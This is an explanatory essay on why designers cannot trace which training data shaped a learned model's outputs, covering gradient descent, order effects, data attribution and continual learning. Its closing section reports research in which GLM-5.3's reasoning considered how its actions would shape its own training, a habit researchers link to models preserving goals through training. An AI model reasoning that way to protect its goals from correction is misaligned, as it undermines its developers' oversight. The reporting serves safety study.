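# Why the designers of self-learning AI systems cannot trace which data shaped which outputs

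## What designers know and what they do not

To make a computer program with machine learning, a programmer writes a general procedure for learning from examples, gathers the examples, and runs the procedure on them. The procedure produces the rules for the task as a long list of numbers, so nobody writes those rules by hand. Chatbots, spam filters, and the systems banks use to score loan applications all work this way.

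People have complained for decades that those who build self-learning AI systems do not understand what they have built. One complaint is that designers can read every line of the algorithm but cannot say which data a given output came from, or how heavily each item counted. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* makes the similar point that developers know in general how the statistical process works, but not how the system arrived at a particular decision about a particular person. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) write in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* that even creators who have the source code, the trained parameters and all the datasets find it difficult or impossible to understand how these combine into a decision.

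Someone who can read an ordinary program's code can usually work out, with patience, why it printed what it printed. For self-learning systems, Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, place the gap in understanding between the procedure for training a system and the system it produces. They see nothing mysterious in the procedure, which students in a first course often have to program themselves. Anyone with access can look at the finished system's numbers, but Duede and Davey call this transparency only in a "numerically trivial sense", because one cannot tell from the numbers what rule the system follows.

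### One step of training

The written procedure is the *learning algorithm*, and running it on data produces the *trained model*. Most of the argument concerns neural networks, which are mathematical functions built from many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a factor called a *weight*, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple threshold-like function. The designers choose the number of units and how they connect, but they do not choose the values of the weights. Different values give a different function, so training amounts to a search for good values.

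The usual method of search is *gradient descent*. It needs a measure of error, for example the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out the basic step for a single weight and a single training example. In words:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

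and in symbols:

w′ = w − ε · g(W, x, y)

Here w is one weight, w′ is its value after the step, x is the training example, and y is the right answer for it. The slope g is how fast the error on this example would rise if w alone increased slightly. The minus sign makes the weight move in the direction that reduces the error, and the learning rate ε, a small number, sets the length of the step. W is the current values of all the weights in the network. As Stein and Raidl stress, the slope depends on every one of them, so no weight moves independently of the rest.

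The order of training records can change both the final model and how much each record affects it, as an example with a single weight shows. Suppose a bank predicts repayment with the rule "score = w × income", where 1 means the borrower repaid and 0 means the borrower defaulted. The weight starts at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. Ruth, whose income is 1, repaid. The model predicted 0.5 for her, so training on her record raises the weight to 0.6. Tom, whose income is 2, defaulted. The model now predicts 1.2 for him, so training on his record lowers the weight to 0.12. If the order is reversed, Tom's record lowers the weight from 0.5 to 0.1, and Ruth's then raises it to 0.28. Ruth's record now changes the weight by 0.18 instead of 0.1, and Tom's changes it by 0.4 instead of 0.48.

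With two records and one weight, anyone can redo the sums. A real network has millions or billions of weights and is trained on a huge number of examples, and its designers normally keep only the final values of the weights. A final value such as 0.12 does not show whether Ruth's record or Tom's shaped it.

The phrase "which data the system used" can mislead, because the trained model does not use its training data when it makes a decision. It computes a score from the new application and the weights, without going back to the records of past borrowers. People who ask which data the system used want to know which of those records moved the weights to their current values during training, perhaps months earlier.

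### What "self-programming" means

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, explains that developers choose a system's architecture, its learning algorithm and the data from which it will learn. They do not typically choose the final values of the weights, which the learning algorithm sets using the data, so they do not wholly determine how the system solves the problem. Zednik sees an advantage in this, since it often produces subtle solutions that a programmer would have been unlikely to find. Writers sometimes call such systems self-programming, but the term overstates what happens, because the systems do not rewrite their own source code and training leaves the learning algorithm unchanged.

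In the broad sense needed for the debate over opacity, a *self-learning* system is one that forms its rules from data instead of getting them from a programmer. *Citizens Versus the Internet* traces the opacity of machine learning to the algorithms' "autonomous and self-learning character", which is reasonable if it means that the algorithms learned their weights from data. But the term also easily suggests a system that keeps changing while people use it. That is *continual learning* (also "continuous learning"), and a self-learning system need not do it.

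Fernández Llorca and colleagues complain that people confuse "self-learning" with "continuous learning" or use one term for both. They define self-learning more narrowly, as finding patterns in data without human supervision, and note that this definition does not specify whether the learning happens before or after release. They define continuous learning as further training during operation. A bank that trains its model in January, freezes the weights and uses them all year has a self-learning system without continuous learning. If the weights change every time a borrower repays or defaults, the system has both, and the model that refused an applicant in March may no longer exist by June.

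Fernández Llorca and colleagues observe that frozen systems can be unpredictable, although people often attribute AI's unpredictability to continual learning. Data can also be hard to trace in a frozen system. Ruth and Tom were already hard to find in the weight of a model that had stopped learning, and continual learning makes tracing them harder.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

Most of the literature on opacity starts from a division that Jenna Burrell made in 2016. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists her three sources of opacity as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing a system that its owners may understand. Technical illiteracy keeps people from understanding code that a trained programmer could follow. Scale and complexity make a system opaque even to people who have both access and training.

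Scale and complexity trouble designers more than secrecy or technical illiteracy does, though this is less true than it used to be. Fernández Llorca and colleagues list the parties who may contribute to one system: data collectors, annotators, makers of training software, and firms whose AI systems are built into other firms' AI systems. A bank's engineers who adapt a model bought from a supplier are designers of the resulting system, but they lack access to much of its history. A contract or court order can force disclosure, and a course can teach the technical skills, but neither would have told anyone how Ruth's record affected a billion weights.

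An episode from 1991 shows that scale and complexity alone can keep a designer from tracing what a network has learned, even when the network is tiny by today's standards. Scientific American's 2016 article *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* describes how Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a computer to steer a Humvee by having it record his own driving, a few minutes at a time. One day the vehicle approached a bridge and swerved. Pomerleau had programmed the network himself, so neither secrecy nor a lack of skill explains why the fault was hard to find. Reading the weights had not helped, because a network spreads what it has learned over many connections instead of storing each rule in one place. He found the fault only after extensive tests of how the network responded to different images. It had been using the grass at the roadside to judge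 the direction of the road, and the appearance of the bridge confused it.

*The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* describes the same problem for a present-day engineer with a faulty chatbot. The engineer could troubleshoot the code but could not make sense of the weights or the billions of calculations that use them.

*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) offers an alternative to Burrell's division. It distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which comes from power structures; "standard" opacity, which comes from the method of processing; and "deep" opacity, which concerns what information the data contain and how that may change with new methods or additional data. The shallow kind is close to Burrell's secrecy. The deep kind has no obvious counterpart in Burrell's list, and it matters most for privacy, because someone might later extract sensitive information from data that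 look harmless now. Burrell's list is adequate for the designer's problem, except that "scale and complexity" still combines two separate questions.

### Two questions about a refused loan

In 2023, the computer scientist and philosopher Anders Søgaard distinguished two kinds of opacity in neural networks, which Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring restate in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026). A network has *training opacity* when experts who inspect it cannot say, in general, how the training data produced its weights. It has *inference opacity* when they cannot say, in general, why it gives a certain output for a certain input.

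Zednik illustrates the difference with a running example in which a bank trains a model on past applicants' income, age and home address, and on whether they repaid on time. The model estimates the risk of lending to someone new. Zednik distinguishes the new applicant, about whom the bank decides, from the past borrowers whose records trained the system.

Suppose the bank turns an applicant down and she asks why. An analyst changes her details one at a time and finds that she would have passed with a different home address. That is a real answer, and perhaps the one she most wanted, but it does not explain how addresses came to count for so much. There may have been a run of defaults on her street in one bad year, or a clerk may have mistyped a postcode and the error spread through the file. The analyst's experiment cannot distinguish between these causes, because it would give the same result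 either way.

Suppose instead that the analyst could name forty past borrowers and tell the applicant that, without their records, she would have got the loan. She would know which records led to the refusal, but not what in her application tied her to those borrowers. It could be her address, her age, or some combination that nobody at the bank had thought of.

A model can have one kind of opacity without the other. The formula "Score = 0.12 × income" has no inference opacity, because anyone can see how it produces a score. Yet if a system had learned the 0.12 from a million records in an order nobody wrote down, no inspection would show which records produced it. The opposite case is a system that scores applicants by combining many thousands of simple repayment rates. A clerk could recompute any one rate from the files, but no one could keep the whole sum in mind.

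Hatherley and colleagues give a separate cause for each. Training opacity arises because learning algorithms are highly sensitive to small changes in the training data, including the order of the examples, which is what happened with Ruth and Tom. Inference opacity arises when a model has more weights than human short-term memory can cope with. If they are right, a cure for one need not touch the other. (The vocabulary varies between authors. Stein and Raidl's "learning opacity" is broader than Søgaard's training opacity and takes in everything puzzling about how weights change during training.)

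The everyday complaint tends to mix up how the input affected an output with how the training data did, and the word "weighted" adds to the confusion because it can apply to either. When *Lost in digitalization* describes how hard it can be to trace how features are "selected, weighted, and combined", it is referring to features of the input, such as a patient's scan or an applicant's address. How heavily a past case counted is a question about training. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) separates the research on the two questions. Feature attribution scores the parts of an input, and training data attribution deals with the training examples. Context attribution falls between them and concerns how passages in the input, such as documents supplied with a question to a chatbot, affect the response.

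### What it means for data to have shaped an output

Even when the question is about training data, "this data shaped that output" can mean three things, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

Tracing an output to training data can mean finding data that the output resembles. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a method that uses a model's internal encoding to turn the model's input and each training document into lists of numbers. The method then returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the input's. The paper labels the result "Similarity not causation" and makes no claim about influence in training.

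It can mean that the output *would have been different without* the data. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) takes this as the natural ideal. Remove a group of examples, train again by the same procedure, and compare the two models on the case in question:

effect of the group = error without the group − error with the group

If nobody knows the right answer for a case, one can still compare the outputs of a model trained with the data and a model trained without it. This is the *counterfactual test*, the standard behind most work on *data attribution*, which estimates how much training examples affect outputs. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed formulas called influence functions that estimate the result without it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that even with retraining, some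 of the difference between two runs may have nothing to do with the missing data, because training involves chance.

It can also mean that the data deserves a share of the credit. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes a method called Data Shapley, which aims to divide that credit fairly. The method comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing joint earnings among partners. Roughly, an example's share is the amount it adds when it joins the training set, averaged over every possible order in which the examples could join one by one.

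These methods can disagree completely. Suppose two past borrowers, Ana and Bo, have identical records, and the bank's model refuses a new applicant if either record is in the training data. Removing one record changes nothing, because the other is still there. By the counterfactual test, then, neither record had any effect, although removing both would have got the applicant her loan. Data Shapley gives Ana's and Bo's records half the credit each, because whichever is added to the data first changes the decision, and each is added first in half of the possible orders. A third borrower, Cy, has a record that is more like the applicant's than theirs are, but it never changes the decision, whatever other records are in the data. A search by resemblance ranks Cy's record first, while the other two methods give it no credit.

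*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make about their data.

The claim that designers cannot trace outputs to training data is truer in some senses than in others. A designer who still has the data can easily search it for examples that resemble an output. Designers can also find out, in principle, how the output would change without a given group of examples, but they would have to retrain the model for each group. Assigning exact credit to each example is far harder because it involves every possible group, and thirty examples already form more than a billion. Designers cannot read the answer off the algorithm or the weights, and the experiments that would supply it soon cost more than anyone will pay.

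Opinions differ on whether designers can trace how data shaped a system's outputs, and whether they need to. Stein and Raidl suspect that this kind of learning is inherently opaque and that some of the opacity may be impossible to remove. Data attribution researchers hold that the influence of training data can be calculated closely enough to be useful without exhaustive retraining. Interpretability researchers would rather make the trained model itself understandable, regardless of which data shaped it. Others hold that a system needs no such trace if it has proved reliable under the right tests.

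## The view that learning is opaque by nature

The view that learning is opaque by nature builds on the possibility that a designer could see everything that happened during training and still not understand it. Philosophers were discussing this possibility before today's neural networks existed. Facchini and Termine describe a version of the view as a "received view" in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable. In this version, opacity is a property of the systems themselves and results from their complexity.

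### Processes too long for anyone to follow

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it, meaning everything in it that bears on whether and why to believe its result. A simulation may be opaque to a student only because the student has not yet read its code, in which case reading the code removes the opacity. A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of these elements, however much the person studies.

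Humphreys thought most processes in computational science were essentially opaque, because a computer takes so many steps so quickly that no person or group could examine each one. He called it "a philosophical fantasy" to suggest that people could in principle work through a simulation without computers.

The number of steps cannot fully explain the opacity, however, as an example from Duede and Davey shows. In 1977 the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The computer checked 1,834 cases over more than a month. No human can go through that proof step by step, yet Duede and Davey call the program transparent to Appel and Haken. The two mathematicians could say at any moment which case the computer was working on and what it was doing,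 because it was doing what they would have done themselves. A training run looks transparent by that standard too, because an engineer can stop it anywhere and say which examples the computer is using and what rule it is following to change the weights.

Humphreys borrows an image from the physicist Steven Weinberg. If a computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature by reading the positions of the molecules. A full log of a training run would be much the same. Each line would make sense (this weight went from 0.31 to 0.32 because of that batch of loan records), but an engineer who read the whole log might still have no idea what the network had learned about borrowers.

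In 2022 the philosopher Florian Boge distinguished between two kinds of ignorance about neural networks, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* summarises as not knowing *how* a network learns and not knowing *what* it learns. Zednik imagines a bank's model that has come to sort applicants into something like character types, without being asked to. It rates one man as a high risk because a combination of his details places him among the "foolhardy". He once fell for a Ponzi scheme, and a bank employee would have noticed nothing odd about him. An engineer could have the complete log of how the weights changed and not suspect that the model contained such a category. Another engineer could discover the category by testing the model, without knowing which past borrowers gave rise to it.

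Humphreys later turned to neural networks. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports that in 2021 he called their opacity "representational" and said we do not know the relevant details of how training updates a network. People do not know how the update formula behaves when a computer applies it millions of times to real data. Humphreys can hardly have meant the formula itself, which fits on one line.

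### Training as a dynamical system

Stein and Raidl take up that question with tools from the study of weather, animal populations and other natural systems. A *dynamical system* describes mathematically how something changes. It consists of the possible states, a starting state, and a rule that turns each state into the next. In training, the state is the list of all the weights, and the rule is the learning algorithm. The training data are the system's surroundings, which affect it as the day's temperature affects an ant colony. They argue that training shares three properties that make complex natural systems hard to understand: sensitivity to the starting state, feedback, and sensitivity to the surroundings.

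They illustrate the first with the logistic map, a simple rule for how a population changes from one generation to the next:

next population = r × population × (1 − population)

The population is a fraction between 0 and 1, and r is its growth rate. With r = 4, a population that starts at 0.51 is at 0.53049 after ten generations, and one that starts at 0.52 is at 0.99577. After one generation the two are still almost equal, at 0.9996 and 0.9984. But the next step depends on how far each falls short of 1, so after two generations they are at 0.0016 and 0.0064, and the second is four times the first.

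Sensitivity of this kind ruins long-range weather forecasts because nobody can measure today's weather exactly. In a neural network, by contrast, a computer draws the starting weights at random, and anyone with access can read them exactly. Stein and Raidl therefore look instead at the strategy for drawing the weights, meaning the probability distribution they come from.

They rely mainly on two experimental papers. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio showed that, with some of the threshold-like functions in a network's units, the strategy strongly affects how many units become *saturated*. A saturated unit receives an input so extreme that its output hardly changes when the input does. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to how much the output responds, so the weights leading into such a unit barely move. If many units are saturated, training may take extremely long or never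 settle. With the hyperbolic tangent, one of these functions, the choice of strategy changed the error on examples outside the training set by up to 12%. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues compared strategies that drew the weights from bell curves differing in a single parameter. On one task, training settled with one curve and failed with the other.

To put the 12% in perspective, Stein and Raidl note that the winners of the main image-recognition contest needed five years, from 2012 to 2017, to cut their error from 16% to 2.3%. The comparison is loose, because a point of error is harder to remove on some tasks than on others. A more serious doubt concerns what counts as a small change, and Stein and Raidl admit that their case depends on this. A wider bell curve shifts nearly all the starting weights at once, which is a much larger change than one from 0.51 to 0.52. The experiments show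 that a seemingly minor setting can determine whether a network learns at all, but not that two runs from almost identical weights drift apart as the two populations do. The papers also helped designers, because each proposed a method for drawing the weights that many engineers still use.

The second property is feedback, as between predators and prey. The number of prey limits how often each predator hunts successfully, and each successful hunt reduces the number of prey. In a network, the change in each weight depends on all the weights and in turn affects how the others change.

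Suppose a model has only two weights, u and v, and its output is u × v × input. How far a training example moves u then depends on v. For the same error and input, u moves twice as far if v is 2 as if v is 1, and does not move at all if v is 0. But v's current value comes from earlier examples, which moved v by amounts that depended on u. An example's effect on a weight therefore depends partly on the other weights, and the example also changes what later examples will do.

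Humphreys remarked that a simulation would no longer be opaque if mathematicians found exact solutions to its equations, since nobody would then need the long computation. Feedback often rules out such solutions in natural systems. Stein and Raidl suggest that feedback may also be why researchers struggle to find a manageable theory of how the weights of realistic networks develop. Without such a theory, researchers have to run the training, watch what happens and generalise from repeated trials.

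Stein and Raidl cite a 2024 paper in which Moritz Herrmann and colleagues argue that machine learning experiments are often biased toward the result the researchers want, that they measure little besides performance, and that key concepts are poorly defined. Some findings have also failed to replicate. These problems make learning harder to understand, but better scientific practice could remove many of them, so they are weak evidence that learning is opaque *by nature*.

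A network must respond to its data to learn anything, but even experts often cannot tell what a change in the data will do. In 2009 Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with easy cases (squares, circles and equilateral triangles) before moving to more varied ones. How well it later did on new shapes depended on whether it had started with the easy cases and on when it switched to the varied ones. In 2019 Guy Hacohen and Daphna Weinshall found that the order of the examples also affected how fast a network learned.

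The most striking case Stein and Raidl describe comes from a 2017 paper by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, who altered one training image so slightly that someone looking through the training images could not have seen the change. The model trained with the altered image changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images.

### The same example in two orders

With Ruth's and Tom's loan records, a change of order altered how *much* each record moved the weight. It can also alter the direction.

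Take a model with one weight, w, that predicts w × x. The weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the measure of error is half the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer y. The slope of that error is (w × x − y) × x. There are two training examples. Both have x = 1, but the right answer is 1 for example A and 3 for example B. Since x is 1, each step of training is

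new w = w − 0.5 × (w − y)

which means that each example moves the weight half of the way to its own right answer.

| Training run | Weight after the first step | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A, then B | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| B, then A | 1.5 | 1.25 |

Compared with training on B alone, A raised the final weight by 0.25 when it came first and lowered it by 0.25 when it came second.

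A is the same in both runs. It always moves the weight towards 1, raising it if it is below 1 and lowering it if it is above. When A comes first, it raises the weight from 0 to 0.5. B then halves the weight's distance to 3, so only half of A's increase remains. When A comes second, B has already raised the weight to 1.5, so A lowers it.

How heavily A counted therefore depends on the starting weight and the learning rate as well as the order. If the weight had started at 2, A would have lowered the final weight even when it came first, from 2.5 to 2.25. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at 0, A raises the final weight in both orders, by 0.09 if it comes first and by 0.07 if it comes second. An engineer can work out A's contribution to any one of these runs, but no single number holds for all of them. People who ask how a system "weighted" an item tend to imagine that the learning algorithm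 assigned it a fixed number that was never recorded.

The example exaggerates the effect of order, because a learning rate of 0.5 is large and designers often train on the same data many times. If this model went through A and B repeatedly at a rate of 0.1, its weight would settle close to 2 in either order, at about 2.05 if B came last in each round and 1.95 if A did. Training on B alone would take the weight to 3, so one could fairly say that A lowers it by about 1, whatever the order.

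Order matters so little there because a single value of the weight fits A and B best, and long training brings the weight close to it from any starting point. In a large network, many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and the order of the examples can affect which one a run ends up with.

### What kind of understanding is missing

Stein and Raidl concede a point that a critic could easily use against them. They write that anyone who has the learning algorithm, its settings, the training data and the source code has "a complete representation of the learning dynamics". Meteorologists never have such a complete representation of the weather. A designer who also keeps the random draws that fixed the starting weights and the order of the examples can have every fact about how the training went.

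According to Stein and Raidl, the designer lacks *pragmatic understanding*, an idea they take from the philosopher Johannes Lenhard. A scientist has pragmatic understanding of a process if she can tell roughly what will happen without doing the exact calculation, and can use that knowledge to control it. Designers often cannot foresee even the broad effects of how they draw the starting weights or order the training examples, so they guess, try it out and adjust.

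The lack of pragmatic understanding, meaning an understanding of what training will do, is a real gap and may well take up more of designers' time than any other. But a result that is hard to predict may still be possible to trace afterwards, and someone who asks which data shaped an output is asking about training that has already happened.

Another of Stein and Raidl's illustrations, a ball resting on the ridge of a roof, helps to separate predicting an outcome from tracing it afterwards. Nobody can predict which side the ball will roll down, because the slightest displacement decides it. But somebody who filmed it could say afterwards which way it went, and perhaps what pushed it. Similarly, nobody can say whether example A will raise or lower the weight without knowing the order, but anyone who knows the order can work it out in two lines of arithmetic.

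Koh and Liang's altered image supports both sides. Inspection could not have revealed what it would do, but they found the alteration with an influence function. So someone may still be able to calculate an effect that no one can see in the data, and in a small enough case an engineer can measure the effect by repeating a recorded run with one example left out.

Stein and Raidl do not deny this. They discuss training in general, which is broader than Søgaard's training opacity. They argue that the three properties are fundamental to learning and that removing them would change how these systems learn. From this they conclude only that some of the opacity may be irreducible.

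The first part of this is convincing, at least for the data. The last step depends on a further premise, that nobody can understand a process with these properties. Stein and Raidl seem unsure of that premise, because they call the search for a coarser level of description promising. Physicists understand a great deal about Weinberg's glass of water in this way, through temperature and turbulence, without tracking individual molecules. Nobody knows yet how much a similar approach can explain about training. Stein and Raidl could find no study of whether an explanation of some feature of training still holds when the data or their order change.

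They also insist that the opacity does not come from the limits of human thought. This is hard to reconcile with their appeal to pragmatic understanding, which is by definition understanding without exact calculation. A mind that could run the whole training in its head would not need pragmatic understanding, so to that extent the opacity they describe depends on what human beings can do.

A trace is still not as good as an explanation. A complete account of how one record affected a billion weights would be like Weinberg's tape, accurate but of little use to a reader. Designers with full access can calculate particular consequences of training if they can pay for the computation, but they may still have no explanation of why those consequences came about that is shorter than the calculation.

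### Opaque to whom?

Zednik starts from the same definition as Humphreys but draws a more hopeful lesson from it. Since the definition mentions a particular person, a system is opaque only to a person who needs to know something about it and does not. Zednik also reads "impossible" in Humphreys's stronger definition in a practical sense. What a person can know depends on time, money and computing power, so better tools for analysis make fewer things impossible to know. Humphreys's impatience with claims about what people could do "in principle" supports this reading. His wording supports it less, because it refers to the nature of the person, which money does not change.

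Other philosophers, including San Pedro in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, treat opacity as a matter of degree. Claus Beisbart's *Opacity thought through* (2021) proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. On such a scale, the model with one weight and two examples is barely opaque, and a large network is very opaque but could become less so.

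Zednik works out who needs to know what by using four questions from David Marr, who studied human and animal vision: what a system does, why it does it, how, and where in the hardware. At the bank, a teller needs to know what to type in and what comes out. A refused applicant wants to know why, and so does a regulator who suspects the model has learned to treat a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk. The engineers who have to repair the model need to know how it works inside.

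Zednik argues that people can often explain why a system behaves as it does by "looking out" at the environment in which it learned, instead of looking inside the system. His example is a well-known, probably untrue story about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It did well on its photographs only because the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. An officer deciding whether to trust the network needs to know about this difference in weather, but doesn't need to know how much any one photograph contributed.

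That explanation does trace the network's behaviour to its training data, but to a pattern that runs through all of the photographs. If someone shuffled them and retrained the network, it would very likely learn to rely on the sky again. Such patterns can survive a change of order that reverses the effect of a single example, as it did with A. A regulator who suspects discrimination may need only a pattern.

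It will not satisfy someone who needs to know what a single record did. Suppose an engineer at the bank discovers that a clerk mistyped one borrower's postcode, and wants to know which applicants the bank refused because of the error. The engineer cannot work that out from general truths about postcodes, because the relevant elements for this question include the long chain of small steps that Humphreys thought no human could follow.

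Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to accounts that attribute all opacity to human limitations, and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has another source. The example with two orders suggests where each side is right. If the engineer asks what the mistyped record did in one run, the obstacles are missing records of the run and the amount of computation needed, and better tools reduce both. If the engineer asks how much the mistyped record matters in general, neither better tools nor greater intelligence would help, because the answer changes from run to run. The most anyone could give is an average over many runs, and when a system keeps learning after release, even its one actual run is unfinished.

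## Why a system that keeps changing itself loses track of its data

With a full record of a single training run, engineers can repeat it without one item of data and see what difference that item made. Many people think this is impossible for a system that keeps changing itself, because each change alters the conditions for the next until nobody can connect the present system with the data that shaped it.

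*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) has a story about a program that evaluates loan applications. Once the program has adapted, its programmer no longer knows what in an application affects its recommendations. Interest rates may now affect them, as the programmer once thought they should. To find out, the programmer would have to go through thousands of recommendations, and even that would test only the one pattern the programmer had thought of.

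The idea that programs might change themselves is much older than today's systems. In 1966 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted that a rapid evolution would begin once programs had a genuine capacity to improve themselves. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium* (1967) he rejected the popular belief that computers can do only what people program them to do.

Self-modification can obscure the effect of data. Later training may erase a record's effect, which leaves little to trace, or it may give a trivial record a large effect.

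### Later training on top of earlier training

The model with one weight reached 1.75 by training on example A, whose right answer is 1, and then on B, whose right answer is 3. The input x was 1 for both, and the learning rate was 0.5. Training on B halved A's effect from 0.5 to 0.25, and a third example would halve it to 0.125. After twenty later examples, it would be less than a millionth. Computers store weights to a limited number of digits, so a run with A and a run without it can eventually end on the same stored number.

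Nobody could then tell from the weight whether A had been in the data. This wouldn't matter to someone asking about the present model, because A would no longer affect anything it does. But it would matter to someone asking about a decision the model made in March, when A still affected it. An engineer would need the March weights to answer that question.

Later training can also enlarge or reverse the effect of an earlier record. Take the model with two weights whose output is u × v × input, and suppose v is 1 and one record raised u from 1 to 1.1. For an input of 1, the record added 0.1 to the output. If later records move v to 3, the same change in u adds 0.3, and if they move v to −1, it lowers the output by 0.1. This can happen even if no later record changes u.

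Old training fades in real language models too. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model updates its own weights when it receives new information. The researchers gave the model a series of short passages, let it update after each one, and tested it every time on questions about all the passages so far. They had not added any protection against forgetting, and accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually as the updates accumulated, though it never collapsed. A passage that the model can no longer recall may still affect how it answers other questions, but this test would not detect that effect.

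### When the system's behaviour decides what it learns next

So far the later examples have been the same whether or not A was in the data, but when a system is in use, they often differ. For example, a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its model's decisions determine which repayment records it collects for the next round of training.

The one-weight model can include a rule of this kind. If the weight is above 1.6 after training on B, the system next trains on example C, whose right answer is 5. Otherwise it trains on D, whose right answer is 0. Each example still moves the weight halfway to its right answer.

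| Training run | Weight after B | Next example | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| With A | 1.75 | C | 3.375 |
| Without A | 1.5 | D | 0.75 |
| Without A, but with C regardless | 1.5 | C | 3.25 |

With A in the data, the final weight is 3.375. Without A it is 0.75, a difference of 2.625. If C had arrived with or without A, removing A would have changed the weight by only 0.125, so the feedback made A's effect 21 times larger.

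Inspecting A would not reveal this. A is an ordinary example that moves the weight towards 1, yet the final weight is much further from 1 with A than without it. This happens because A moved the weight past 1.6, a threshold that appears in neither A nor the learning algorithm. In the bank's case, that threshold would depend on the lending policy and on who happened to apply.

Recording each contribution to the weight does not help either. The final weight of 3.375 is the sum of 0.125 from A, 0.75 from B and 2.5 from C. These figures are correct, but they make A look negligible, even though C is in the data only because of A.

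An engineer with a perfect log of A, B and C could still misjudge how much A mattered. If she deleted A and retrained on the other two, she would get 3.25 and conclude that A hardly mattered. To get the right answer, she would need D, which the system never encountered. At the bank, D would be the record of a loan that the bank never made, so no file could contain it. For the counterfactual test, someone has to work out what data the system would have collected without A, as well as save the data it did collect.

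The factor of 21 depends on numbers chosen for illustration. A has a large effect only because the limit of 1.6 lies between 1.5 and 1.75. With a limit of 1.4 or 1.8, the system would have received the same third example either way, and A's effect would have been 0.125. Most records in a large file probably don't change which examples the system receives later. But nobody can identify the few that do by looking at them, and their effects may not fade. If the same rule picks every later example, the run with A keeps receiving C and its weight approaches 5, while the run without A keeps receiving D and its weight approaches 0.

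### Training on text the system wrote

In SEAL, a model produces its own training data. When it receives a passage, it writes a list of the passage's implications, which Zweiger and colleagues call a *self-edit*, and then trains on that list. To teach the model to write useful self-edits, they had it write several for each passage, trained a copy of the model on each one, and tested the copies on questions about the passage without showing them the text. They then trained the model on the self-edits that had worked best.

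Before this training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%. Adding implications the model wrote before it had learned to write self-edits raised the score to 39.7%, and using implications from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, raised it to 46.3%. After two rounds of learning to write self-edits, the small model reached 47.0% using its own implications.

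Most of the improvement therefore came from sentences that were not in the original data. An engineer who traces one of SEAL's answers will probably arrive at a sentence the model wrote. That sentence depends on the source passage and on the model's weights at the time, which depend on earlier self-edits. Without an early passage, the model might have written differently about all the later ones. As with C and D, deleting that passage from the log and retraining on the rest would keep sentences that the model might never have written without it.

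Zweiger and colleagues ran into a related problem during training. Whether a self-edit helps depends on the model's weights at the time, so a score recorded with an older version may not apply to the current one. They therefore used only self-edits and scores from the current version.

Even so, SEAL changes less of itself than its name suggests. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects data or changes the software around the model. But in both SEAL and the follow-up, the model produces only training data and settings such as the learning rate, and a fixed procedure updates the weights. The designers can still read the learning algorithm, but they cannot know in advance what text it will run on.

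Developers of commercial models also train them on their own output. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, says that the agents of an earlier version, GLM-4.5, learned partly through "iterative self-distillation", or repeated training on a model's own output. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai later trained GLM-5.3 on its own attempts at tasks in a large and varied set of simulated workspaces. In this kind of training, called *reinforcement learning*, a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do what scored well, so its behavior determines what it learns from.

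In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe transcripts of routine tests that they reviewed for the safety organisation Apollo Research. In some of them, GLM-5.3's written reasoning considered how its actions would shape future models. For example, it reasoned that training could reinforce a bad action taken now and make similar actions more likely later, and it used this in deciding how to act. Nobody had prompted it to do so, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models.

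Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. They worry about it because a model with bad goals would need such reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals and pursue them afterwards. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it assumed its developers shared. They guess that the habit developed from reasoning about how to earn a high score during reinforcement learning.

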